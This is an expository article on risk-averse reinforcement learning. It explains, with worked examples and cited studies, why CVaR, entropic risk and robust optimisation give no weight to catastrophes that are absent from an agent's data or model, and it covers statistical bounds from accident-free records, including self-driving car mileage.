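# Why risk-averse agents cannot weigh catastrophes absent from their experience or model

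## How a risk-averse agent learns, and three ways a catastrophe can be missing

Risk-averse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents to give extra weight to their worst outcomes. An agent is a system that acts repeatedly and receives a score for the results, like the software that drives a car. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the best average score. Risk-averse learning gives up some of that average to make bad outcomes rarer or milder, and researchers propose it for self-driving cars, robotic surgery, healthcare and finance. However, an agent can give extra weight only to outcomes that its data or its model of the world contains, and some of the worst accidents are in neither.

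### States, actions and returns

At every step the agent is in some *state*, which for a car might be its position, its speed and the colour of the traffic light ahead. It takes an *action*, such as braking, then receives a *reward* (a number, negative when the step is penalised) and enters a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the total reward over the run is the *return*. The *loss* is the return with its sign reversed, so a return of −12 is a loss of 12. Many algorithms multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts as 0.86.

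The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states, actions and rewards and gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. The same overview shows an MDP with three states and two actions. One action leads from one state to another with probability 0.7, and most of the remaining transitions have probability zero.

An agent that starts with this whole table of probabilities can calculate a good policy without any experience. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, calls this planning, and uses "reinforcement learning" only when the agent starts without a model and must learn from samples of its interactions with the world. An agent can also combine the two. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a model-based learner builds a model and uses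 it, while a model-free learner learns a good policy directly by trial and error. A learner may also be offline, meaning that it has a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot collect more.

A risk-averse agent needs more from either source of information, because it must know the spread of possible returns, not just the average. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, note that existing planning algorithms for two popular risk measures work only with full access to the transition probabilities. A planner thus gets its bad outcomes from the numbers its designers wrote down, while a learner gets them from the accidents and near misses in its record.

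### Value-at-risk and CVaR on ten drives

A *risk measure* turns a whole distribution of losses into one number, which the agent then tries to minimise. *Value-at-risk* at level $\alpha$ is the smallest loss that the agent exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give definitions that, with $\alpha$ for the level, read

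$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)=\inf\{t : F_L(t)\ge 1-\alpha\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du,$$

where $F_L(t)$ is the probability that the loss $L$ is at most $t$.

Suppose a car makes ten drives and arrives late by 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 12 and 26 minutes. The average loss is 8 minutes. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst fifth is two drives. The other eight losses are all 8 minutes or less, so value-at-risk is 8 minutes. CVaR is the average of the two worst losses, (12 + 26)/2 = 19 minutes.

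If the worst drive had been 260 minutes late instead of 26, value-at-risk would still be 8, because it marks only where the tail begins. CVaR would rise to 136. CVaR appeals to people who worry about accidents in large part because it reflects the size of the worst losses.

Löhr and colleagues also give a second formula, which suits learning algorithms better:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_v\left\{v+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-v)_+\big]\right\}.$$

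Here $(L-v)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold $v$, or zero if it does not. With $v = 8$, one drive exceeds the threshold by 4 minutes and another by 18, so the average excess over all ten drives is 2.2, and 8 + 2.2/0.2 is again 19. For a fixed threshold, the formula uses only an ordinary average, which an algorithm can estimate from samples.

Both calculations treat the ten drives as if they were the true distribution, with a probability of one tenth for each. That makes the result a *plug-in estimate*. The general recipe is to average the $\lceil \alpha N\rceil$ largest of $N$ losses, rounding the count up. At $\alpha = 1$ this gives the plain average, 8. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it gives 26, and at $\alpha = 0.01$ it gives 26 once more, since the record has nothing worse to offer. (Papers that work with returns in place of losses average the lowest returns, which comes to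 the same thing.)

A common training method applies the recipe almost literally. As Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the algorithm runs a batch of $N$ episodes, picks out the $\alpha N$ with the worst returns and adjusts the policy to do better in those. With 400 episodes and $\alpha = 5\%$, twenty episodes steer the learning. Their Guarded Maze shows what the adjustment is for. Reaching the target earns 16 points and each step costs one point, up to a limit of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a payment that averages 32 points. The short path has the better average return and the long path has the better CVaR, so a risk-averse agent ought to walk around. (The standard method failed to learn this, because the long path hardly ever turned up among the worst episodes from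 which it learned.)

An agent can also estimate the tail of its returns without sorting finished episodes. Two actions can have the same expected return and very different risks, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so an agent choosing between them needs more than the mean for each. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the entire distribution of the return $Z$ for every state and action. Its modern form comes from *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017). The method uses the fact that the return from the current state has the same distribution as the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state. After each step, the algorithm moves its current estimate towards the reward just received plus its discounted estimate for the next state. Many versions store the distribution as quantiles, for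 example ten of them at levels 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Weighting all ten equally gives roughly the average return, while weighting only the lowest two approximates the CVaR for the worst fifth. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) sets out this weighting scheme in general form. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gets a similar effect by drawing quantile levels at random from the lower end only.

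### Chance and ignorance

This distribution can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses the example of an automated taxi that has to keep its journeys short. At the start of a day, the taxi does not know which roads are busy. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, ignorance of the true probabilities, and it shrinks as the taxi drives around and learns more about the roads. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings also make journey times vary, however well the taxi knows the city. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, chance that remains even when the probabilities are known. The direct route through the centre is fastest on average but occasionally takes extremely long, when heavy traffic and a run of red lights coincide.

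The usual risk-averse objective concerns aleatoric uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues state that their return distribution describes "the intrinsic randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment" and does not measure uncertainty about the environment itself. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise defines risk through the inherent uncertainty in the environment. Rigter and colleagues reviewed earlier methods for optimising the CVaR of the total return and found that all of them assumed access to the true MDP for training or planning. In the taxi's case, CVaR guards against a run of red lights on the assumption that the figures for the lights are right. If the taxi wrongly believes that an underpass never floods, the calculation still runs, using the wrong figure.

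Rigter and colleagues mention that CVaR can also be read mathematically as protection against errors in the model, but the next section proves that this covers only errors that do not involve a probability of zero. Usage of the term "epistemic uncertainty" also varies. Greenberg and colleagues apply it to the guard in their maze, but the guard appears at random in a fifth of all episodes, which is chance by the standard of the taxi example.

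More information reduces epistemic uncertainty by definition. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the hazards that agents face, therefore describes epistemic dangers as those an agent can avoid once it has enough knowledge. This is reassuring if the agent learns by hitting an obstacle that dents its bumper, but less so if it learns about a cliff by going over the edge.

### Catastrophes and traps

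A *catastrophe* is an outcome so bad that later good performance cannot make up for it. A car that arrives 26 minutes late can win back the time over the following month, but no amount of later punctuality can make up for killing its passenger. A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never regain good performance, such as the bottom of a ravine. Catastrophes and traps often occur together, but not always. After a fatal accident the car may still work and be free to drive on, so the death is a catastrophe even though the agent is not in a trap.

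Training in episodes tends to hide traps. When a simulated car plunges into the ravine, the episode ends and the next begins at the depot with an undamaged car. The agent can make the same mistake a thousand times and learn from each, which it could not do on a real road, where the car cannot be reset after a plunge.

### Unsampled, excluded and undescribed

An *unsampled catastrophe* can happen but has not occurred in the agent's data. Löhr and colleagues show the effect in a small driving task, where a car must reach a target cell on a grid and plans offline from a fixed dataset. A short route crosses three hazard cells and ends in a crash in about 27% of drives, but still has a higher average reward than the long detour. If the three cells are equally dangerous, each has roughly a one in ten chance of causing a crash, so about a third of the time, ten recorded visits to a cell would include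 no crash. An agent that estimates the danger by counting crashes would then put it at zero. In the experiment, the agent that minimised CVaR using such counts took the short route for as long as the data contained no crash, as did the agent that maximised average reward.

An *excluded catastrophe* is one that the agent's model could express but gives probability zero. For example, a planner for lorries might have a model that contains the states "bridge standing" and "bridge collapsed". Its designers trust the inspection reports, so they enter zero for the probability of going from standing to collapsed. Designers often write zeros into models because most transitions in most models really are impossible, and leaving them out keeps the calculation manageable. The planner ignores the risk of collapse even though engineers have documented many collapsed bridges, because it uses the probability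 in its model. The same event can be both unsampled and excluded, because an algorithm that fits a model by simple counting gives zero probability to every transition absent from the record.

An *undescribed catastrophe* is one that the agent cannot distinguish from harmless outcomes using its states, observations or hypotheses. Suppose an agent driving a tanker lorry records its position, fuel and arrival time, and is rewarded for punctual deliveries. A valve leaks into a reservoir that supplies a town, but the lorry arrives on time and its log entry is identical to one for an ordinary delivery. The catastrophe happened within the agent's own experience, but its data contain no record of it. Perceptual aliasing is a milder, everyday version of this problem in robotics. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a camera image of a door that could come from many places in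 a building, each of which may call for a different action.

These absences need different fixes. More driving may add the missing crash to the record, unless the agent's caution keeps it off the road where the crash would occur. In the bridge case, someone has to change a number. In the leaking valve case, there is no number to change until someone adds a sensor, a state or a hypothesis that distinguishes a leak from a normal trip.

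*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) introduces CVaR as a measure that safety-critical applications use to prevent rare but catastrophic events. Yet the rarer an event is, the more likely it is to be missing from a record of any given length. Someone who fears a fatal collision might lower $\alpha$ from 20% to 1%, and then to 0.1%, so that the agent focuses on a smaller share of its worst outcomes. In the ten drives above, that share contains only the 26-minute delay at both 1% and 0.1%. CVaR weights only the outcomes in the record, so lowering $\alpha$ gives no weight to a collision that was never recorded.

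## Why weighting the tail gives nothing to an outcome of probability zero

CVaR has a second definition, which makes this limit easy to prove. The first definition averages the worst outcomes of one distribution. The second looks at many distributions, each a distorted copy of the first, and takes the highest average loss among them. Mathematicians call this the dual form. With $\alpha$ for the level, Löhr and colleagues give it as

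$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\sup\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;:\; Q\ll P,\ \frac{dQ}{dP}\le\frac{1}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

$P$ is the distribution the agent uses, whether a model or a sample, and $Q$ is a distorted copy. The ratio $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ multiplies the probability of each outcome. The condition $Q\ll P$ (read "$Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$") means that any event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$.

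### Raising a probability and creating one

Each of the ten late drives has a probability of one tenth, and $\alpha=0.2$ limits the factor to 5, so no drive's probability can rise above one half. The distortion with the highest average loss puts one half on the 26-minute drive, one half on the 12-minute drive and nothing on the other eight. The average is 19 minutes, the same as before.

For any finite list of outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, the distorted probabilities are $q_i=w_i p_i$, where each factor $w_i$ lies between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and the $q_i$ add up to 1. If $p_i=0$, then $q_i=0$ for every permitted factor. Adding up the outcomes in an event $A$ gives

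$$Q(A)\le \frac{P(A)}{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=1\%$, weighting the tail can raise an event's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, but it leaves a probability of zero unchanged.

A smaller $\alpha$ permits larger factors, up to 100 at $\alpha = 1\%$ and 1,000 at $\alpha = 0.1\%$. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) describe $1/\alpha$ as a budget for distortion and point out that multiplication changes only nonzero probabilities. As $\alpha$ falls to zero, CVaR becomes the *essential supremum* of the loss, the largest loss once we ignore everything of probability zero. So even an agent that prepares for the worst case in this sense considers only outcomes in the support of its distribution.

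The same holds for an agent that plans over many steps. Godbout and Durand work with a result that distorts the probabilities of the next state at every step and multiplies the factors along the way. In the lorry planner's model, the chance of going from "bridge standing" to "bridge collapsed" is zero, and no factor changes that. (Their main finding concerns a separate problem. An algorithm that chooses the factors one step at a time can overestimate how good a policy's CVaR is, even when the model is correct.)

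This limits how far CVaR protects against errors in the model. If the taxi's model gives a flooded underpass a probability of 1% and the true probability is 4%, CVaR at the 20% level already allows for the error, because it can multiply the 1% by up to 5. CVaR allows for no error if the model gives the flood a probability of zero.

### Entropic risk and other risk measures

Another popular measure, *entropic risk*, has no fixed limit on the factor. It takes the exponential of the loss before averaging, so large losses count for far more than small ones. *InFlow* (2026), a paper on energy storage, gives its dual form, which for a loss $L$ and a degree of risk aversion $\gamma>0$ reads

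$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\gamma L}\big]=\sup_{Q\ll P}\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\frac{1}{\gamma}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}.$$

The last term replaces the cap with a penalty, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$. The best distortion multiplies each probability by $e^{\gamma L}$ and then rescales the total to 1. With $\gamma=0.001$, a loss of 10,000 gets a factor of about 22,000 before rescaling, but if its probability is zero, it stays zero. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) sets the divergence to infinity whenever $Q$ gives weight to something that $P$ excludes, so the penalty rules out any other way of adding the outcome. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) applies the formula to long-run costs in an MDP, where the worst case is again taken only over transition probabilities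 with $Q\ll P$.

The particular formula hardly matters, because most risk measures in use are *law-invariant*, meaning that they depend only on the distribution of the loss. Suppose two models differ only in that one includes a bridge whose collapse would cost ten million and has probability zero. Both models give the same distribution of losses, so every law-invariant measure assigns them the same risk. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) expresses this in dual form for all convex law-invariant risk measures, with an infinite penalty on every $Q$ that is not absolutely continuous with respect to $P$.

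### A thousand trips without a crash

An agent that learns from experience can arrive at a zero without anybody writing it down. Suppose a trip costs 1 if it goes well and 10,000 if it ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash is 0.001. The average cost is about 11. The worst 1% of trips consists of the crashes, which make up 0.1% of all trips, and 0.9% of ordinary trips, so the true CVaR at the 1% level is

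$$\frac{0.001\times 10{,}000+0.009\times 1}{0.01}=1{,}000.9.$$

The dual form gives the same figure. It multiplies the probability of a crash by 100, from 0.001 to 0.1, and $0.1\times 10{,}000+0.9\times 1=1{,}000.9$.

Suppose the agent has a record of 1,000 trips and does not know the true probability. The chance that the record contains no crash is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In that case every recorded trip costs 1, so the plug-in estimate of CVaR is 1 at every level, and entropic risk is also 1 for every $\gamma$. Distorting the probabilities changes nothing, since the only outcome in the record already has all the probability.

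| Crashes in 1,000 trips | Chance of such a record | Plug-in CVaR, worst 1% | Plug-in CVaR, worst 0.1% | Plug-in entropic risk, $\gamma=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 37% | 1,001 | 10,000 | 3,137 |
| 2 | 18% | 2,001 | 10,000 | 3,808 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 3,001 or more | 10,000 | 4,206 or more |
| Average over records | | 1,001 | 6,323 | about 2,200 |
| True value | | 1,001 | 10,000 | 3,137 |

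At the 1% level, the estimates average out to the true value over many records, but an agent that has only one record may well have one with no crash in it. At the 0.1% level, even the average estimate is much too low. This increase in risk aversion raises the true value tenfold but doesn't change the estimates from crash-free records, so the average error grows. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) examines a similar optimistic bias in estimates of entropic risk.

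### Robust objectives that reweight the sample

*Distributionally robust optimisation* is the obvious method to try for giving weight to outcomes of probability zero. It builds an *ambiguity set* of distributions close to the sample and minimises the worst expected loss over that set. Minimising CVaR is already one example, with the permitted distortions as the set. Whether another set does better depends on the measure of closeness used to define it.

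Many sets use a *φ-divergence*, which applies a convex function $\phi$ to the ratio between the new probability and the old one, and then averages. Giving probability $q$ to an outcome absent from the sample adds a term to the divergence equal to $q$ times the slope that $\phi$ approaches for very large ratios. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, lists these slopes. The slope is infinite for the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, so a set based on it can only reweight the sample, whatever the set's radius. In the 1,000-trip example, a KL set around a crash-free record contains only the record's own distribution.

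The slope is finite for some other divergences, such as total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. In principle, sets based on these divergences can include distributions that give new outcomes positive probability. According to the survey, however, researchers often require $Q\ll P$ anyway. With a finite sample, the worst-case search then covers only the observed points, so it remains a finite convex problem.

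Papers that favour other methods sometimes overstate this point. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) treats all φ-divergence sets as confined to the sample's support. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) limits the claim to divergences with an infinite slope. The difference is often small in practice because KL sets and restricted sets are so common.

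### Sets that can reach an unseen outcome

Swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence changes the picture. A *likelihood region* contains every distribution $p$ for which $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\le r$, where $\hat p$ is the observed distribution. These are the distributions under which the data would have been reasonably likely. For a record of $n$ trips with no crash, and a crash probability of $p$, the divergence is just $-\log(1-p)$. If the designer keeps every $p$ that makes the record at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting value does, then $r=\log(1/0.15)/n$ and

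$$p\le 1-0.15^{1/n}.$$

After 1,000 trips the bound is 0.0019, so the worst-case CVaR at the 1% level is about 1,896. This is higher than the true value of 1,001 and far higher than 1.

The 1,000 in this calculation came from the record. The designer chose the 15% and, because every recorded trip cost 1, also had to supply the possibility of a crash and its cost of 10,000. If the designer had listed a scratched bumper costing 50 as the worst possible outcome, the same record would have given about 10. A worst outcome costing ten million would have given about 1.9 million. *Data-driven aerodynamic shape design with distributionally robust optimization approaches* (2023) notes that the standard version of this method assumes a finite set of possible outcomes, known in advance.

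*Wasserstein balls* define closeness differently. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the sample. Because the distances between outcomes are finite, any positive radius allows some probability to move to any outcome on the designer's list.

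In the trip example, let the distance between two outcomes be the difference in their costs, which is 9,999 for an ordinary trip and a crash. A radius of 10 then allows a crash probability of about 0.001, and the worst-case CVaR at the 1% level is 1,001. That matches the true value only because 10 happens to be the right radius. For a crash-free record and a radius of $\varepsilon$, the worst-case CVaR is $1+100\varepsilon$ until the whole tail consists of crashes. Only the 1 comes from the data, since the designer chooses $\varepsilon$. With the same record, a radius of 20 gives 2,001.

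*Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2020) tests the approach on failures in networks such as power grids. A network with $n$ parts that can fail has $2^n$ failure states, and most of them have never occurred. In a small example with three unreliable nodes, a planner buys capacity on the connections and pays 1,000 for each unit of unmet demand. A planner that treats the sample frequencies as the true probabilities needs at least 1,000 observations to get within 5% of the best achievable cost. A planner that uses a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.001 does much better, and its results vary less from one sample to the next.

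The choice of distance mattered as much as the choice of method. Subramanyam and colleagues first measured distance by the number of nodes that differ between two failure states, so one failure is closer to normal operation than three. They then considered a distance that makes all different states equally far apart. Under this distance, the worst case puts probability only on states in the sample and on the single worst state, total network failure. No radius makes the resulting plan better than the plan based on the sample alone. A useful distance has to reflect engineers' knowledge of which failures are more likely.

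The radius is just as hard to choose. Subramanyam and colleagues prove a formula for a radius large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence. For three nodes, 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, it gives about 0.51, some 500 times the radius in their example. Designers therefore often use cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-back data. This works badly for a hazard that is missing from the data. In the trip example, every held-back trip also costs 1, so if caution adds to that cost, cross-validation favours a radius too small to produce any caution.

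At the other extreme, a designer can make the radius as large as the greatest distance between any two outcomes. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) explains, the method then considers the worst case over the entire support set. But the designer has to specify that set too, and an outcome outside it still gets no weight.

### Three agents and a dangerous shortcut

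Löhr and colleagues compare reweighting with a likelihood region in their driving task. The map is an 11 by 13 grid with 64 free cells. Six of these are hazard cells, which form a block three rows deep and two columns wide across the direct road. Entering a hazard cell causes a crash with probability 0.1. Each step subtracts 1 point, a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the target adds 40. The short route takes 8 steps and scores 20.4 points on average, even with its 27% crash rate. The safe detour takes 26 steps and always scores 14.

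The agents' fixed dataset contains 1,000 crash-free observations of every safe cell and $k$ observations of every hazard cell, with $k$ set to 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 13, 20, 30, 40 or 50. For each $k$ the experiment generates 150 random datasets. Each agent plans one route per dataset and drives it 1,000 times.

The first agent estimates each cell's crash probability by counting and maximises the average reward. The second uses the same counts but minimises CVaR over the worst 10% of drives. The third, the credal agent, also works with the worst 10%, but it gives each cell a credal set instead of a single estimate and plans for the worst values in these sets. Each set is the likelihood region described above, which contains every crash probability that makes the cell's record at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting probability does. For a hazard cell with no recorded crash, the highest probability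 in the set is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

The first agent kept driving into the hazard and crashed in 27% of drives, averaged over all values of $k$. It earned an average of 19.1 points, less than the short route offers, because when $k$ was small it sometimes avoided a cell with a recorded crash by driving through a fourth hazard cell.

The second agent's choice of route depended on whether its data contained a crash. With one observation per cell, there is a 73% chance that all three hazard cells in a given column have clean records. With eight observations, the chance is 8%. Once the danger showed up in the counts, the agent's risk aversion worked as intended and it switched to the detour, because the worst tenth of drives on the short route are all crashes.

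The credal agent took the detour at every value of $k$ and never crashed. It has the same attitude to risk as the second agent, so its success is due to the credal sets.

A larger map gave the same ranking. It has 8,126 free cells and a belt of 329 hazard cells, each with a crash probability of 0.012, and the shortcut crashes in about 13.5% of drives. The CVaR agent with point estimates took the shortcut up to $k=67$. At $k=90$ it still crossed the hazard in 73% of the datasets, and it was safe only from $k=167$. At 90 observations, about a third of hazard cells would by chance have no recorded crash, so the agent could probably find a path through those cells. The credal agent again never crashed.

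Löhr and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated hospital triage, where a program must send each patient home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis incurs a loss of 20, compared with 6 to 8 for giving a healthy patient unnecessary care. They varied how many septic patients with unusual symptoms were in the training data. A method that trains on the worst losses avoided catastrophic decisions when the data contained some of these patients, but failed as badly as ordinary training when it contained none. The credal method's CVaR stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 throughout.

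The driving task demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but it favors the credal agent in several ways. The agent knows from the start that any cell might cause a crash and that a crash carries a penalty of 8. It therefore faces only an unsampled catastrophe, never an excluded or undescribed one. Even "catastrophe" is a strong word here, because the reward for a single successful drive exceeds the penalty for a crash.

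The dataset also happens to contain far more observations of the safe cells. The credal agent avoids cells with little data, and in this task those are the dangerous ones. If the safe cells had only 50 crash-free observations each, the 25 cells along the detour would have a combined worst-case crash probability of 61%, compared with 4.6% in the experiment, and the detour would look terrible too. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that the agent prefers the detour only if its cells are sampled often enough. A harmless road with few records would look as dangerous as the hazard. Counting visits also requires a small number of separate cells. A real car hardly ever encounters exactly the same situation twice, so it would need a neural network to generalise between situations.

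Finally, a crash probability of one in ten is very high. The credal sets shrink with every crash-free observation, and under the experiment's settings, about 100 such observations of each hazard cell would be enough for the credal agent to take the shortcut too. Such a record is practically impossible when one entry in ten ends in a crash, but with a crash probability of one in 10,000, it would occur 97% of the time across the three cells on the short route.

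## What a record without accidents can prove

A record without accidents makes high accident probabilities implausible but cannot exclude low ones. A short calculation gives the lowest probability that the record makes implausible.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trip has the same probability $p$ of an accident and no trip affects another. The chance of $n$ trips without an accident is then $(1-p)^n$, which falls as $p$ rises. If $\delta$ is the smallest chance we are willing to put down to luck, the largest $p$ that remains compatible with the record solves $(1-p)^n=\delta$:

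$$p_{\max}=1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

This formula set the upper end of the credal sets in the driving task, where $\delta$ was 0.15. The usual choice is 0.05, for 95% confidence. For large $n$ the bound is close to $-\ln(\delta)/n$. Since $-\ln(0.05)$ is almost exactly 3, the bound at 95% confidence is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true probability were above the bound, a record this clean would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the true probability has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, because that chance would depend on what we believed before seeing the record.

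The table multiplies the bound by the cost of each of two accidents from the earlier examples, a crash that costs 10,000 and a bridge collapse that costs 10 million. An ordinary trip costs 1.

| Trips without an accident | Upper bound on the probability | Expected cost per trip at the bound, crash | Expected cost per trip at the bound, collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0295 | 295 | 295,000 |
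| 10,000 | 0.00030 | 3 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000030 | 0.03 | 30 |

A million trips without an accident more or less establish that the crash risk is small, adding at most 3% to the cost of a trip. But the same record is consistent with a collapse risk whose expected cost is 30 times that of the trip itself, or about 3,000 times for an agent that minimises CVaR at the 1% level. The true risk may be far smaller, but the record can't show that. The number of accident-free trips required grows in proportion to the harm, so it takes about 30 million to show that the expected cost of a collapse is below the cost of the trip itself.

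### How many miles a self-driving car needs

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same test requires 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, because both are more common than deaths.

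A fleet with no deaths also needs the fewest miles to demonstrate its safety. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, it would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. A much bigger advantage would show up sooner. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

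Real mileage has now almost reached the first of these figures. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, lists driverless miles for five urban areas totaling 271 million by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. Those rounded figures imply about 58 such crashes for the human drivers and about three for Waymo, a gap far too large to be luck.

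The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar result from federal crash reports and about 50 million of Waymo's miles. *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* (ConsumerAffairs) reports that the rate of crashes a person would normally report to the police was 68% lower, and the rate of injury crashes 81% lower. Some of the advantage may have little to do with the driving software. *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) cites critics who say that comparing new, sensor-filled cars with the average human-driven car, old models included, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

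Deaths are much harder to judge. Waymo (2026) counts fatal and serious injuries together in its headline comparison. At the 2013 human rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that the fleet matches human drivers. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The fleet added about 50 million miles in the three months between its last two reports. At that pace, it would need more than forty years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

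### How much depends on the prior

To put a probability on $p$ itself, we need a prior, a distribution that describes our beliefs before the first trip. Laplace's *rule of succession* starts by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After $n$ trips without an accident, the probability of an accident on the next trip is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

After 1,000 clean trips, the rule gives a probability of 1 in 1,002. But before the first trip it gives one half, which nobody believes about driving. Someone who starts from one in a million, with a prior from the same mathematical family, gets $1/(1{,}000{,}000+n)$ after $n$ clean trips, or 1 in 1,001,000 after 1,000. The record is consistent with both answers, though they differ by a factor of about a thousand.

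In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which doesn't require a complete prior. An assessor states only a confidence $\theta$ that the accident probability is at or below an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and a lower limit that no real machine's accident probability could fall below. Of the many priors that fit these statements, the method picks the one that gives the least support to the claim under test, that the accident probability is no higher than some bound $p$.

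For a clean record, the least favourable prior puts a weight of $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the remaining weight just above $p$. Bad cars of that sort are the hardest to tell from good ones. The odds in favour of the claim after $n$ clean miles are then approximately

$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}.$$

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the claim is that the car is as safe as a human driver, and the engineering goal is for it to be a hundred times safer. Driving 275 million miles without a death multiplies the odds by about 19, whatever they were at the start.

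| Belief before the first mile | Confidence that the car matches human drivers after 275 million clean miles | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All death rates equally plausible (Laplace) | 95% | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the goal is met | 99.4% | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the goal is met | 68% | 476 million |

The optimistic assessor needs about 200 million fewer miles than Laplace's method requires. Other evidence has to justify that reduction, and Zhao and colleagues suggest simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The formula gives the same result even if the assessor's 90% confidence comes from wishful thinking. However, no amount of accident-free driving supports a bound below $\varepsilon$, because the assessor claimed no knowledge of rates that low.

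Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior. The prior that is most pessimistic about one question, such as whether the death rate is below a bound, can be optimistic about another, such as the expected death rate.

### Events of a kind never seen

The rule of three applies to an accident that someone has already named. A record can also lack kinds of event that nobody thought to list, and their total probability is called the *missing mass*. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of kinds of event that occur exactly once in the record, divided by the total number of events in it.

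If you remove one event from the record at random, the rest will contain another of the same kind unless that kind occurred only once. The share of one-off events therefore indicates how likely the next event is to be of a new kind.

Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 unusual events on the road, and 20 of them, such as a sofa in the fast lane, are the only ones of their kind. The estimated share of events that are of a kind not yet seen is then 20/10,000, or about one in 500. Adding a margin for sampling error, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ logged events, gives an upper bound on the total probability of everything unseen.

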